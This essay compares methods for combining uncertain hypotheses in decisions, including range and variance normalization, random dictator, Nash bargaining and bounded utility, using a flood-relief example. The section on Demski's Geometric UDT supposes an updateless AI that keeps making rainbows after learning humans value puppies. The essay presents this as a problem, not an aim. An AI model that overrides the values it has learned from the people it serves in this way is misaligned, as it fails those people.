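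People also bind themselves, often sensibly. Someone on a diet throws away the biscuits because she would eat them, and a gambler asks a casino to bar him because he would go in. Both remove an option that they would otherwise take and later regret, whereas the agency removes an option it would never take. The agency might have ordinary reasons to keep the controls out of the building, such as the risk that an intruder or a careless clerk would use them. But an expected utility maximizer would also take that risk into account, because it lowers the expected utility of installing the controls.

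Cancelling the controls helps only if the agency measures its ranges over the options it still has. Bushong and colleagues ask how "sticky" a range is once a person has formed it. In their example, a day labourer queues for work knowing that she might get a job paying $155, then gets an offer of $105 for the same hours. If she has to decide quickly, they suspect that she is still thinking of the $155 and that this makes the offer look small. They leave open how long such an effect lasts. If the agency's ranges were sticky, the landowner could exploit it just by showing it the key.

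### Do people rescale values like this?

Experiments on learning suggest that people rescale values and keep the rescaled values after their options change. In *Two sides of the same coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021), 800 participants learned by trial and error which symbols earned the most points. The symbols came in fixed pairs, in which one symbol gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. The reward was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others, so the four kinds of symbol were worth 7.5, 2.5, 0.75 and 0.25 points on average.

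The experimenters then rearranged the pairs. When participants had to choose between a symbol worth 2.5 points and one worth 0.75, they picked the one worth 0.75 more than half the time. Rescaling each original pair to run from 0 to 1 gives the 0.75-point symbol a score of 1, because it was the better of its pair, and the 2.5-point symbol a score of 0, because it was the worse of its pair. An agent that fully rescaled the values would therefore make this mistake every time. The participants made it less consistently, as if they had rescaled only partly. They made it more often when the original learning task was easier.

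*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reanalyses earlier experiments and proposes another explanation, that people also reward themselves internally for reaching the goal of picking the better symbol. In one data set, the range model best described about 52% of participants and the new model about 45%. The effect doesn't seem limited to humans. A study described in Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* found that both species preferred an option that had been the better one in its old pair to one that gave a reward more often.

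These experiments are evidence that rescaled values mislead people who use them in a new choice context. They don't show that anyone normalizes separately within each hypothesis, because both kinds of pair were real and participants didn't have to consider which kind was real.

### Advocates who report their own values

The people who supply the estimates for each hypothesis can lie. Suppose the relief agency asks its northern office how many people each option would save in a northern flood, and asks its southern office the same question about a southern flood. Each office wants to protect its own district.

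Under normalization, neither office gains by multiplying or dividing all its figures by ten. Aziz points out that dividing would help under a rule that favours whoever is worst off. Normalization also helps voters who wouldn't have thought of exaggerating. As Menton observes, a voter who wants the most influence gives her favourite the top score and her least favourite the bottom one, and normalization does this for everybody.

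The offices can still lie about the options in between. Let the credence in a northern flood be 0.55, and let the agency have a third option, a central depot:

| | Flood in the north (credence 0.55) | Flood in the south (credence 0.45) | Expected lives saved | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck north | 200 | 0 | 110 | 0.55 |
| Truck at depot | 140 | 100 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Truck south | 0 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 |

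If both offices are honest, the truck goes to the depot. If the northern office says that a truck at the depot would save nobody in a northern flood, the depot's score drops to 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. The truck then goes north and saves 12 fewer people in expectation. The southern office can't prevent this by exaggerating how useful the depot would be in a southern flood, because even a perfect score there would give the depot only 0.45 overall.

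With only two options, an office has no middle option to lie about. It could change its scores only by calling the options equal or reversing their order, and neither would help it.

Offices that can also propose options have another tactic, which a commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* noticed in Armstrong's method. That method divides each utility function by the gap between its best policy and a random draw among the functions. If each agent chooses which action to submit for the draw, it might submit one that is slightly worse for itself and much worse for the others.

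For example, suppose two agents each value their own favourite action at 10 and the other's at 0. The random draw is worth 5 to each, so both gaps are 5 and the agents have equal weight. Now suppose the first agent instead submits an action worth 9 to itself and −90 to the other. The draw becomes worth 4.5 to the first agent and −40 to the second, so the gaps are 5.5 and 50, and the first agent has about nine times the second's weight. That agent gets its favourite action, and nobody carries out the harmful one. The commenter adds that two agents could agree to submit the same action, which might let them gang up on a third.

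In the relief agency, the southern office would propose opening the dam. This would sacrifice nothing, because opening the dam changes nothing in a southern flood, and the office's report of the dam's effects could be entirely accurate. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong acknowledges that scaling by the range gives people an incentive to lie but considers the problem unavoidable in bargaining.

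The agency doesn't have to bargain, because it can estimate the effects of its options itself or fix the list of options before it consults anyone. Checking the reports afterwards is harder, because if the flood comes in the south, the agency never finds out how many people a truck at the depot would have saved in the north.

### Expected utility has a different weakness

An expected utility maximizer is more vulnerable to exaggeration than an agent that follows the rule. If the northern office multiplies its figures by ten and the agency believes it, the agency gives northern lives ten times the weight it should. The mugger is an extreme case of an advocate who exaggerates. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that taking tiny probabilities so seriously would let anyone "yank my chain just by making a few unfounded assertions".

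The natural defence is to be more sceptical of bigger claims. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first, doubting a promise of 20,000 livres much more than a promise of 100. The mugger overcomes this by asking for Pascal's credence that he would keep any promise, and only then naming the reward. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that Pascal shouldn't have answered before hearing the offer. It also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that we should doubt a claim more the more people it would affect. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 10^15 others, so the agency's credence that it is in that position might be about 10^−15. The stranger's promise is then worth one life in expectation, less than the five he demands, and raising the number doesn't help him.

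*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this reasoning would also make us start out almost certain that humanity can do nothing about global warming, because so many future people would benefit if it could. Yudkowsky doubts that the usual grounds for scepticism are enough. A common way to set credences is to give less to hypotheses that take longer to describe, but an enormous number can have a very short description, so the stakes can grow much faster than the credence shrinks. Some claims about enormous stakes are also harder to dismiss than a stranger's claim to have magic powers. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* draws on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

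Still, the mugger needs the agency to give his story more credence than it may deserve. If its credence were below 5 × 10^−15, the agency would maximize expected utility by keeping its money. The landowner and the bookmaker can exploit the agency even when its credence in every hypothesis is exactly right. The key opens the dam and the die is fair, but the agency can still send the truck south and take the bet.

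## Do other ways of combining hypotheses avoid these problems?

The landowner's key works because the agency measures the stakes in a northern flood from the best option to the worst, and opening the dam is by far the worst. The agency could measure the stakes differently, combine the hypotheses through a bargaining procedure, or stop normalizing and cap its utilities. The dam example can test each alternative. In hundreds of lives, sending the truck north is worth 2 in a northern flood and 0 in a southern one, sending it south is worth 0 and 1, and opening the dam is worth −98 and 0. The credences are 0.6 for a northern flood and 0.4 for a southern one, so the truck should go north.

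### Variance instead of range

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour variance normalization, which gives the options' values the same variance in every hypothesis. If there are n options with mean utility μ(h) in hypothesis h, the agent calculates the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance,

σ(h) = √( Σ [u(a, h) − μ(h)]² / n ),

and divides every utility in h by it.

One argument for variance again measures a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference, but uses straight-line distance. The indifferent list nearest to (0, 2, 10) is then (4, 4, 4), where every entry is the mean of the original list, and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Every entry now affects the distance, so (0, 2, 10) and (0, 9, 10) have different standard deviations, 4.3 and 4.5. The paper argues for this distance because it treats all directions alike, but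 acknowledges that it isn't obviously the right one.

The other argument comes from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote changes the result. Suppose we don't know how an agent's credence is divided among theories, and we add a small amount of credence, ε, to one of them. Take two options whose values differ by δ according to that theory. The addition shifts their relative value by about ε × δ, so the chance that it changes the decision is proportional to δ. If it does, the decision improves by δ according to that theory. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to δ², and the average of δ² over all pairs of options is twice the variance. If we counted only the chance of changing the decision, we would equalize the average difference between options instead. In the paper's view, the size of the improvement should count too, and variance is the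 only measure that both arguments support.

The paper argues against normalizing by range with the example of Sophie, who must not lie to a murderer because she has 1% credence in absolutism, even though she has 99% credence in bounded utilitarianism. Normalizing by variance can permit the lie, depending on the other decisions she might face. If absolutism permits half of her possible options, telling the truth is two standard deviations better than lying on that theory, which contributes 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 in favour of the truth. If the lie would save a family of five, utilitarianism contributes 0.99 × 5 / σ in favour of lying, where σ is the standard deviation of its values in lives. She should lie if σ is below about 250. If she might often face decisions affecting thousands of people, σ is above this threshold and she still should not lie.

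Narrow variance normalization fails the test in the flood example. When the two trucks are the only options, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so truck north scores 0.6 × 2 / 1 = 1.2 and truck south scores 0.4 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.8. Adding the dam changes the standard deviations to 46.7 and 0.47. Truck north then scores 0.03 and truck south 0.85, so the truck goes south. The landowner needs a deadlier dam than before, one that would kill 145 people instead of 101.

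Like every narrow method, variance normalization reduces to a majority vote when there are two options, so it still allows the cycles and the money pump. Gustafsson lists it among the methods that can require a series of choices with a lower expected value on every theory than the opposite choices. Unlike range normalization, it is also sensitive to duplicate options.

### One scale for every menu

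Broad normalization removes the cycles by using one scale for all menus. It can also handle the kindergarten case, where a majority vote gave four children an extra toy and let the fifth die. Peitler and Schlag add four imaginary alternatives to that case. In each, one of the healthy children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. If these alternatives are included when setting the scale, 1,000 toys are worth almost as much as 1,001, so curing the fifth child scores nearly 5 against 4 for the extra toys.

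But Peitler and Schlag also prove that if society's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, respect unanimity and treat people alike, then society's ranking of the options on a menu must depend either on which other options are on the menu or on what people think of options that aren't on it. Narrow normalization has the first kind of dependence and broad normalization has the second. The theorem applies to a planner who knows only each person's preferences and has no common unit for comparing them. The relief agency can count lives, so it doesn't have to accept either kind of dependence.

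The second kind of dependence is no better for the agency. With broad range normalization, as calculated earlier, the truck always goes south if the dam is on more than about 1% of the menus. The version that *Statistical normalization methods* prefers, which averages the variance across menus, is even more sensitive. Under it, the truck goes north only if the average variance in a northern flood is less than nine times the average in a southern one, which means below about 2.25. The northern variance is 1 on menus without the dam and 2,179 on menus with it, so the truck goes south if the dam is on even one menu in 1,700.

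The agent therefore needs a prior over menus, and the facts of the flood don't determine which one. On a subjective view of probability, the fundamental prior that the paper recommends is a psychological fact about the agent. Two agencies with the same forecast, the same trucks and no dam could then send their trucks in opposite directions because one of them once thought dams were more common. Broad normalization also divides by a separate number in each hypothesis, so the decision still depends on the partition.

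### A random dictator

Stuart Armstrong's method in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* compares the best option with a random draw instead of with the worst option. Applied to worlds, the draw picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its credence, and the agent does whatever is best if that hypothesis is true. If π(h) is the best option in h and π(rd) is this random dictator policy, the agent divides the utilities in h by the gap

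G(h) = E[u | π(h), h] − E[u | π(rd), h]

and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total.

The random dictator sends the truck north 60% of the time. In a northern flood this is worth 1.2 on average, 0.8 less than the best option. In a southern flood it is worth 0.4, which is 0.6 less than the best. Dividing by these gaps gives truck north a score of 0.6 × 2 / 0.8 = 1.5 and truck south a score of 0.4 × 1 / 0.6 = 0.67. Adding the option of opening the dam doesn't change either score, because opening it isn't best in either hypothesis and the random dictator never does it. Listing an option twice doesn't change the scores either.

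The landowner can still redirect the truck with the improved dam from the last section, which would save 101 people in a southern flood. Opening the dam is then the best option in that hypothesis, so the random dictator opens it 40% of the time. The northern gap rises from 0.8 to 40 and the score for sending the truck north falls to 0.03, so the truck goes south.

Another weakness, which Armstrong points out, is that the method counts credence twice. A hypothesis with a high credence counts for more in the total, and it also has a smaller gap, because the random dictator usually does what is best in it. In the flood example, odds of 3 to 2 became scores in the ratio 9 to 4. If nine of ten equally likely hypotheses favour one of two options, each by the same amount as the tenth favours the other, the ratio is 81 to 1. Armstrong says that the obvious corrections make the result discontinuous.

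With two options, squaring the odds doesn't change the winner, so Armstrong's method is still a majority vote and the money pump still works. With three options, it can eliminate a good compromise. In the last section's example, a central depot competed with two trucks that could each save 200 people. At a credence of 0.6 in a northern flood, the depot saves 124 people in expectation and the north truck saves 120. Range normalization chooses the depot by 0.62 to 0.6, but Armstrong's method chooses the north truck by 1.5 to 1.38.

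### Letting the hypotheses bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to a different problem, how people with conflicting aims should divide the benefits of an agreement. They specify a fallback, which is what happens if they don't agree. Then they choose the option, or the lottery over options, that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the parties and use the agent's credences as exponents. With hypotheses in place of theories, the agent maximizes

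Π [u(a, h) − d(h)]^p(h),

where d(h) is the utility of the fallback if h is true. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the fallback in every hypothesis. Multiplying all the utilities in one hypothesis by a constant multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the parties need no common unit.

Suppose the relief agency's fallback is to send nothing, which is worth 0 in both floods. If the truck goes north with probability x, the product is (2x)^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, which is largest when x = 0.6. Opening the dam would only reduce the northern gain, so x = 0.6 is still best when opening the dam is an option, and this is also true of the improved dam.

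This protection requires the agency to toss a weighted coin that sends the truck north with probability 0.6. The coin's expected utility is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.88, compared with 1.2 for always sending the truck north, so the coin saves 32 fewer lives in expectation. The probability would stay at 0.6 even if sending the truck north could save 9,900 people, because the number of lives enters the product only as a constant factor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this result for any two options when the fallback gives each theory its worse option.

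Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to such coin tosses. Suppose an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution is to toss a coin, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms rule this out, because the value of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' values. Peitler thinks the toss appeals to us partly because people like to be given a chance, and partly because it breaks ties and restrains a biased arbitrator. The first reason doesn't apply to a hypothesis such as a northern flood, which isn't a person who can value being given a chance.

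Peitler's alternative is a form of range normalization that sets the fallback, rather than the worst option, to 0, and adds the parties' scores instead of multiplying them. If we weight the scores by credence, truck north beats truck south by 0.6 to 0.4, and the dam is ineligible because it is worse than sending nothing in a northern flood. But an attractive option can still distort the decision. In the depot example, if the credence in a northern flood is 0.45, the depot scores 0.59, truck south 0.55 and truck north 0.45. If a helicopter then becomes available that would save 400 people in a northern flood and nobody in a southern one, the other options' scores for a northern flood halve, and the depot's total falls to 0.43. The agency now sends the truck south, which still scores 0.55, even though it could do the most good in the north.

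### Choosing the fallback

With bargaining, much of the difficulty becomes choosing the fallback, because neither a moral theory nor a flood has a natural one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory the value of its worst available option. For the agency, adding the dam would then lower the northern fallback from 0 to −98. In a northern flood, sending nothing, or even sending the truck south, would be so much better than that fallback that bargaining could add little more. The product of the gains would be largest if the truck always went south. They therefore suggest using the worst value among undominated options only, which excludes the dam.

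Suppose the river might also not flood, in which case sending the truck only wastes fuel. If the fallback is to send nothing, then sending the truck in either direction is worse than the fallback when there is no flood, so neither option is eligible. The agency must leave the truck in the garage, however likely a flood is and however little the fuel costs. Using the worst undominated option as the fallback prevents this, but the result is hardly better. With the earlier credences of 0.3 for a northern flood, 0.2 for a southern flood and 0.5 for no flood, the agency sends the truck north with probability 0.3, sends it south with probability 0.2, and keeps it in the garage with probability 0.5 to save fuel.

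The outcome of bargaining also depends on which decisions the agent considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in two theories and faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people.

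If Jenny considers the choices together, she lets the two die and gives to the work against extinction, which in the paper's numbers is worth 9 on both theories. If she considers them separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. The four combinations are worth 10, 9, −9 and −10 on either theory, so tossing the coins has an expected value of 0 on both. An agency would make the same mistake if it considered separately one decision that matters mainly if the flood is in the north and another that matters mainly if it is in the south.

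Exponents give bargaining some protection against changes in the partition. If the agent splits a hypothesis into two copies with the same utilities, the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent, so the product stays the same. But splitting a hypothesis into cases that disagree can change the outcome. In the example with two drugs, the clinic bargains from a fallback of treating nobody. It always gives drug b if it lists bacterium and virus, but gives drug a with probability 0.275 if it lists the two bacterial strains separately.

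### Puppies and rainbows

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) wants an AI to learn what humans value, and uses Nash's product to address whether an updateless AI would act on what it learned. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should use its initial credences to choose one policy for all situations in advance, instead of changing its credences as it learns.

Suppose humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will find out which. Filling the universe with the one humans value is worth 100 if that is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. Filling it with the other is worth 0. Making whichever one humans value has an expected utility of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies, so the updateless AI uses what it learns to decide which to make.

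The answer changes if people's values also cover other possible worlds. Someone who values puppies then also cares whether the AI would have made puppies in the world where humans value rainbows. Demski calls such values nosy neighbours. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if humans value rainbows and 0 otherwise, for an average of 100. Always making puppies averages 90, and making what humans value still averages 95. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

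Demski's solution is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. The fallback is the policy of an agent that does update, and the AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. This rules out always making rainbows, which leaves the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90. The AI can do no better than the fallback in this example, because every additional universe of rainbows means one fewer of puppies. Demski also suggests using the hypotheses' probabilities as exponents in the product, so that the result depends less on how the agent divides up the hypotheses.

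One commenter on the proposal thought that making rainbows was right, because if both hypotheses care equally about every world, the AI should make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski replied that this is right if the 50–50 split is itself what we value, but not if it expresses our uncertainty about values we already have. In that case, always making rainbows risks a complete and avoidable failure by our true values. They disagree over whether an agent should maximize expected utility or accept less of it to guarantee something under each hypothesis. The relief agency's coin provides the same kind of guarantee, at a loss of 32 lives.

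Demski acknowledges that the method fails if any two hypotheses are exact opposites, even if both are improbable. A gain under one is then a loss under the other, so every eligible policy leaves both gains at zero. The product is therefore zero too, however much a policy would achieve under the other hypotheses, and the agent has no reason to prefer that policy to the fallback. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy improves on any other under all of them. He suggests requiring improvement only for a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values.

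### Must everyone gain?

The requirement that no party lose is more reasonable for real negotiators. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might cooperate because they reason alike. He shows that, when their options can be varied smoothly, they must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, or they will miss changes that would benefit them all. But he argues against choosing the weights by normalizing the utilities.

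In Treutlein's example, one party can give up 1 to benefit the other by 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer in return. The two utility functions have the same variance and the same range, so normalizing by either one recommends the sacrifice. The first party would refuse to take part, because it would end up with −1 instead of the 0 it would have without a deal. Treutlein prefers methods that choose a bargain directly, and suggests that such agents might independently settle on Nash's method.

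If two equally likely floods replace the two parties, the sacrifice is clearly right, because the agency gives up one life in one case to save three in the other. Unlike the parties, hypotheses can't reject a deal or be harmed by one. Treutlein's argument is good evidence against normalizing between agents, but his remedy would make a single agent refuse worthwhile risks, such as burning fuel when the river might stay dry.

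Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The two approaches handle dominated options about equally well, but bargaining makes the agent too willing to randomize, and its answer depends on how broadly the decision is described. To illustrate the problem with randomizing, they consider a donor torn between helping poor people and helping animals. Many people would split the money. Nash's method ranks splitting it equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum, but they doubt that those people would be indifferent. They think defenders of bargaining should appeal to its greater resistance to fanaticism.

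### One utility function for every world

An agent can also resist fanaticism without normalizing, by using a single utility function that has an upper and a lower limit. For example, the agency could value saving L lives at

v(L) = L / (1,000 + |L|),

with L negative for lives lost. However many lives are at stake, v stays between −1 and 1. Truck north has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1 and truck south 0.4 × 0.091 = 0.036, with or without the dam. The partition doesn't matter either, as long as the agency applies v to each final outcome before it averages. The mugger who promises 10^15 lives can offer at most 10^−9 in expectation, less than the 0.005 that his price of five lives is worth. The village below the volcano still evacuates, because a 1% chance of saving 5,000 people is worth eight times as much as saving one person for certain.

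The agency now prefers saving 10,000 people for certain, which is worth 0.909, to a 90% chance of saving a million, which is worth 0.899. No number of lives would bring the value of that 90% chance up to 0.9. The agency's choices can also depend on what else is happening in each world. Suppose other rescuers will save 10,000 people in a northern flood whatever the agency does. If the agency applies v to the total, sending the truck north adds only 0.001 in expectation, so it sends the truck south. The agency could count only the lives that its own decision affects, but then its choices would depend on how many decisions it evaluates together.

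Every way of combining hypotheses has some problem of this kind. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) cites a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. Suppose you can save one person for certain, or accept a 99% chance of saving ten. Each further step multiplies the number of people by ten and reduces your chance of saving them by 1% of its current value. After a thousand steps, the chance has fallen to about 1 in 23,000 and the number of lives is a one followed by a thousand zeros.

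An expected utility maximizer takes every step, so it prefers the final gamble to saving one person. A bounded agent refuses some step, even though that step would save ten times as many lives with only a slightly lower probability. An agent using per-hypothesis range normalization, with every outcome of the gamble listed separately, takes each step by a vote of 99 to 1 but prefers saving one person to the final gamble. It avoids both recklessness and timidity by having cyclic preferences.

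Newberry and Ord accept the circle as a drawback of their version of the parliament of moral theories. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes will decide, which encourages compromise, but the option with the most votes then wins. In the flood example, 60 of the 100 delegates vote for "truck north" and none vote for the dam. Making decisions one at a time can still lead to a series of choices that is worse than another. Making a lifetime's decisions together would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result.

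Plain expected utility avoids the circle and counts every life equally, but it leads to fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. There are about 10^19 insects, so even a one-in-a-million credence that they can suffer amounts to 10^13 sentient insects in expectation, more than a thousand for every human. If she counts their suffering equally, she should devote nearly all her time and money to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this arguably inappropriate, but they don't consider it settled that fanaticism is a mistake.

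The table compares the methods. "Loss from separate choices" means that a series of choices can leave the agent worse off under every hypothesis, at least in expectation.

| Method | Flood with the dam | Unchosen options matter | Loss from separate choices | Partition matters | Problem with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | South | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ignores their size when there are two options |
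| Narrow variance | South | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ignores their size when there are two options |
| Broad range or variance | South, unless the dam is rare | Only through the prior over menus | No | Yes | A 1% theory can overrule a 99% theory |
| Random dictator | North | If best in some hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Ignores their size when there are two options |
| Nash bargaining, fixed fallback | North with probability 0.6 | No | Yes | Yes | Any hypothesis can block an option |
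| Range above a fixed fallback | North | If best in some hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Any hypothesis can block an option |
| Bounded utility of total outcomes | North | No | No | No | Nearly ignores differences between very large stakes |
| Plain expected utility | North | No | No | No | Fanaticism |
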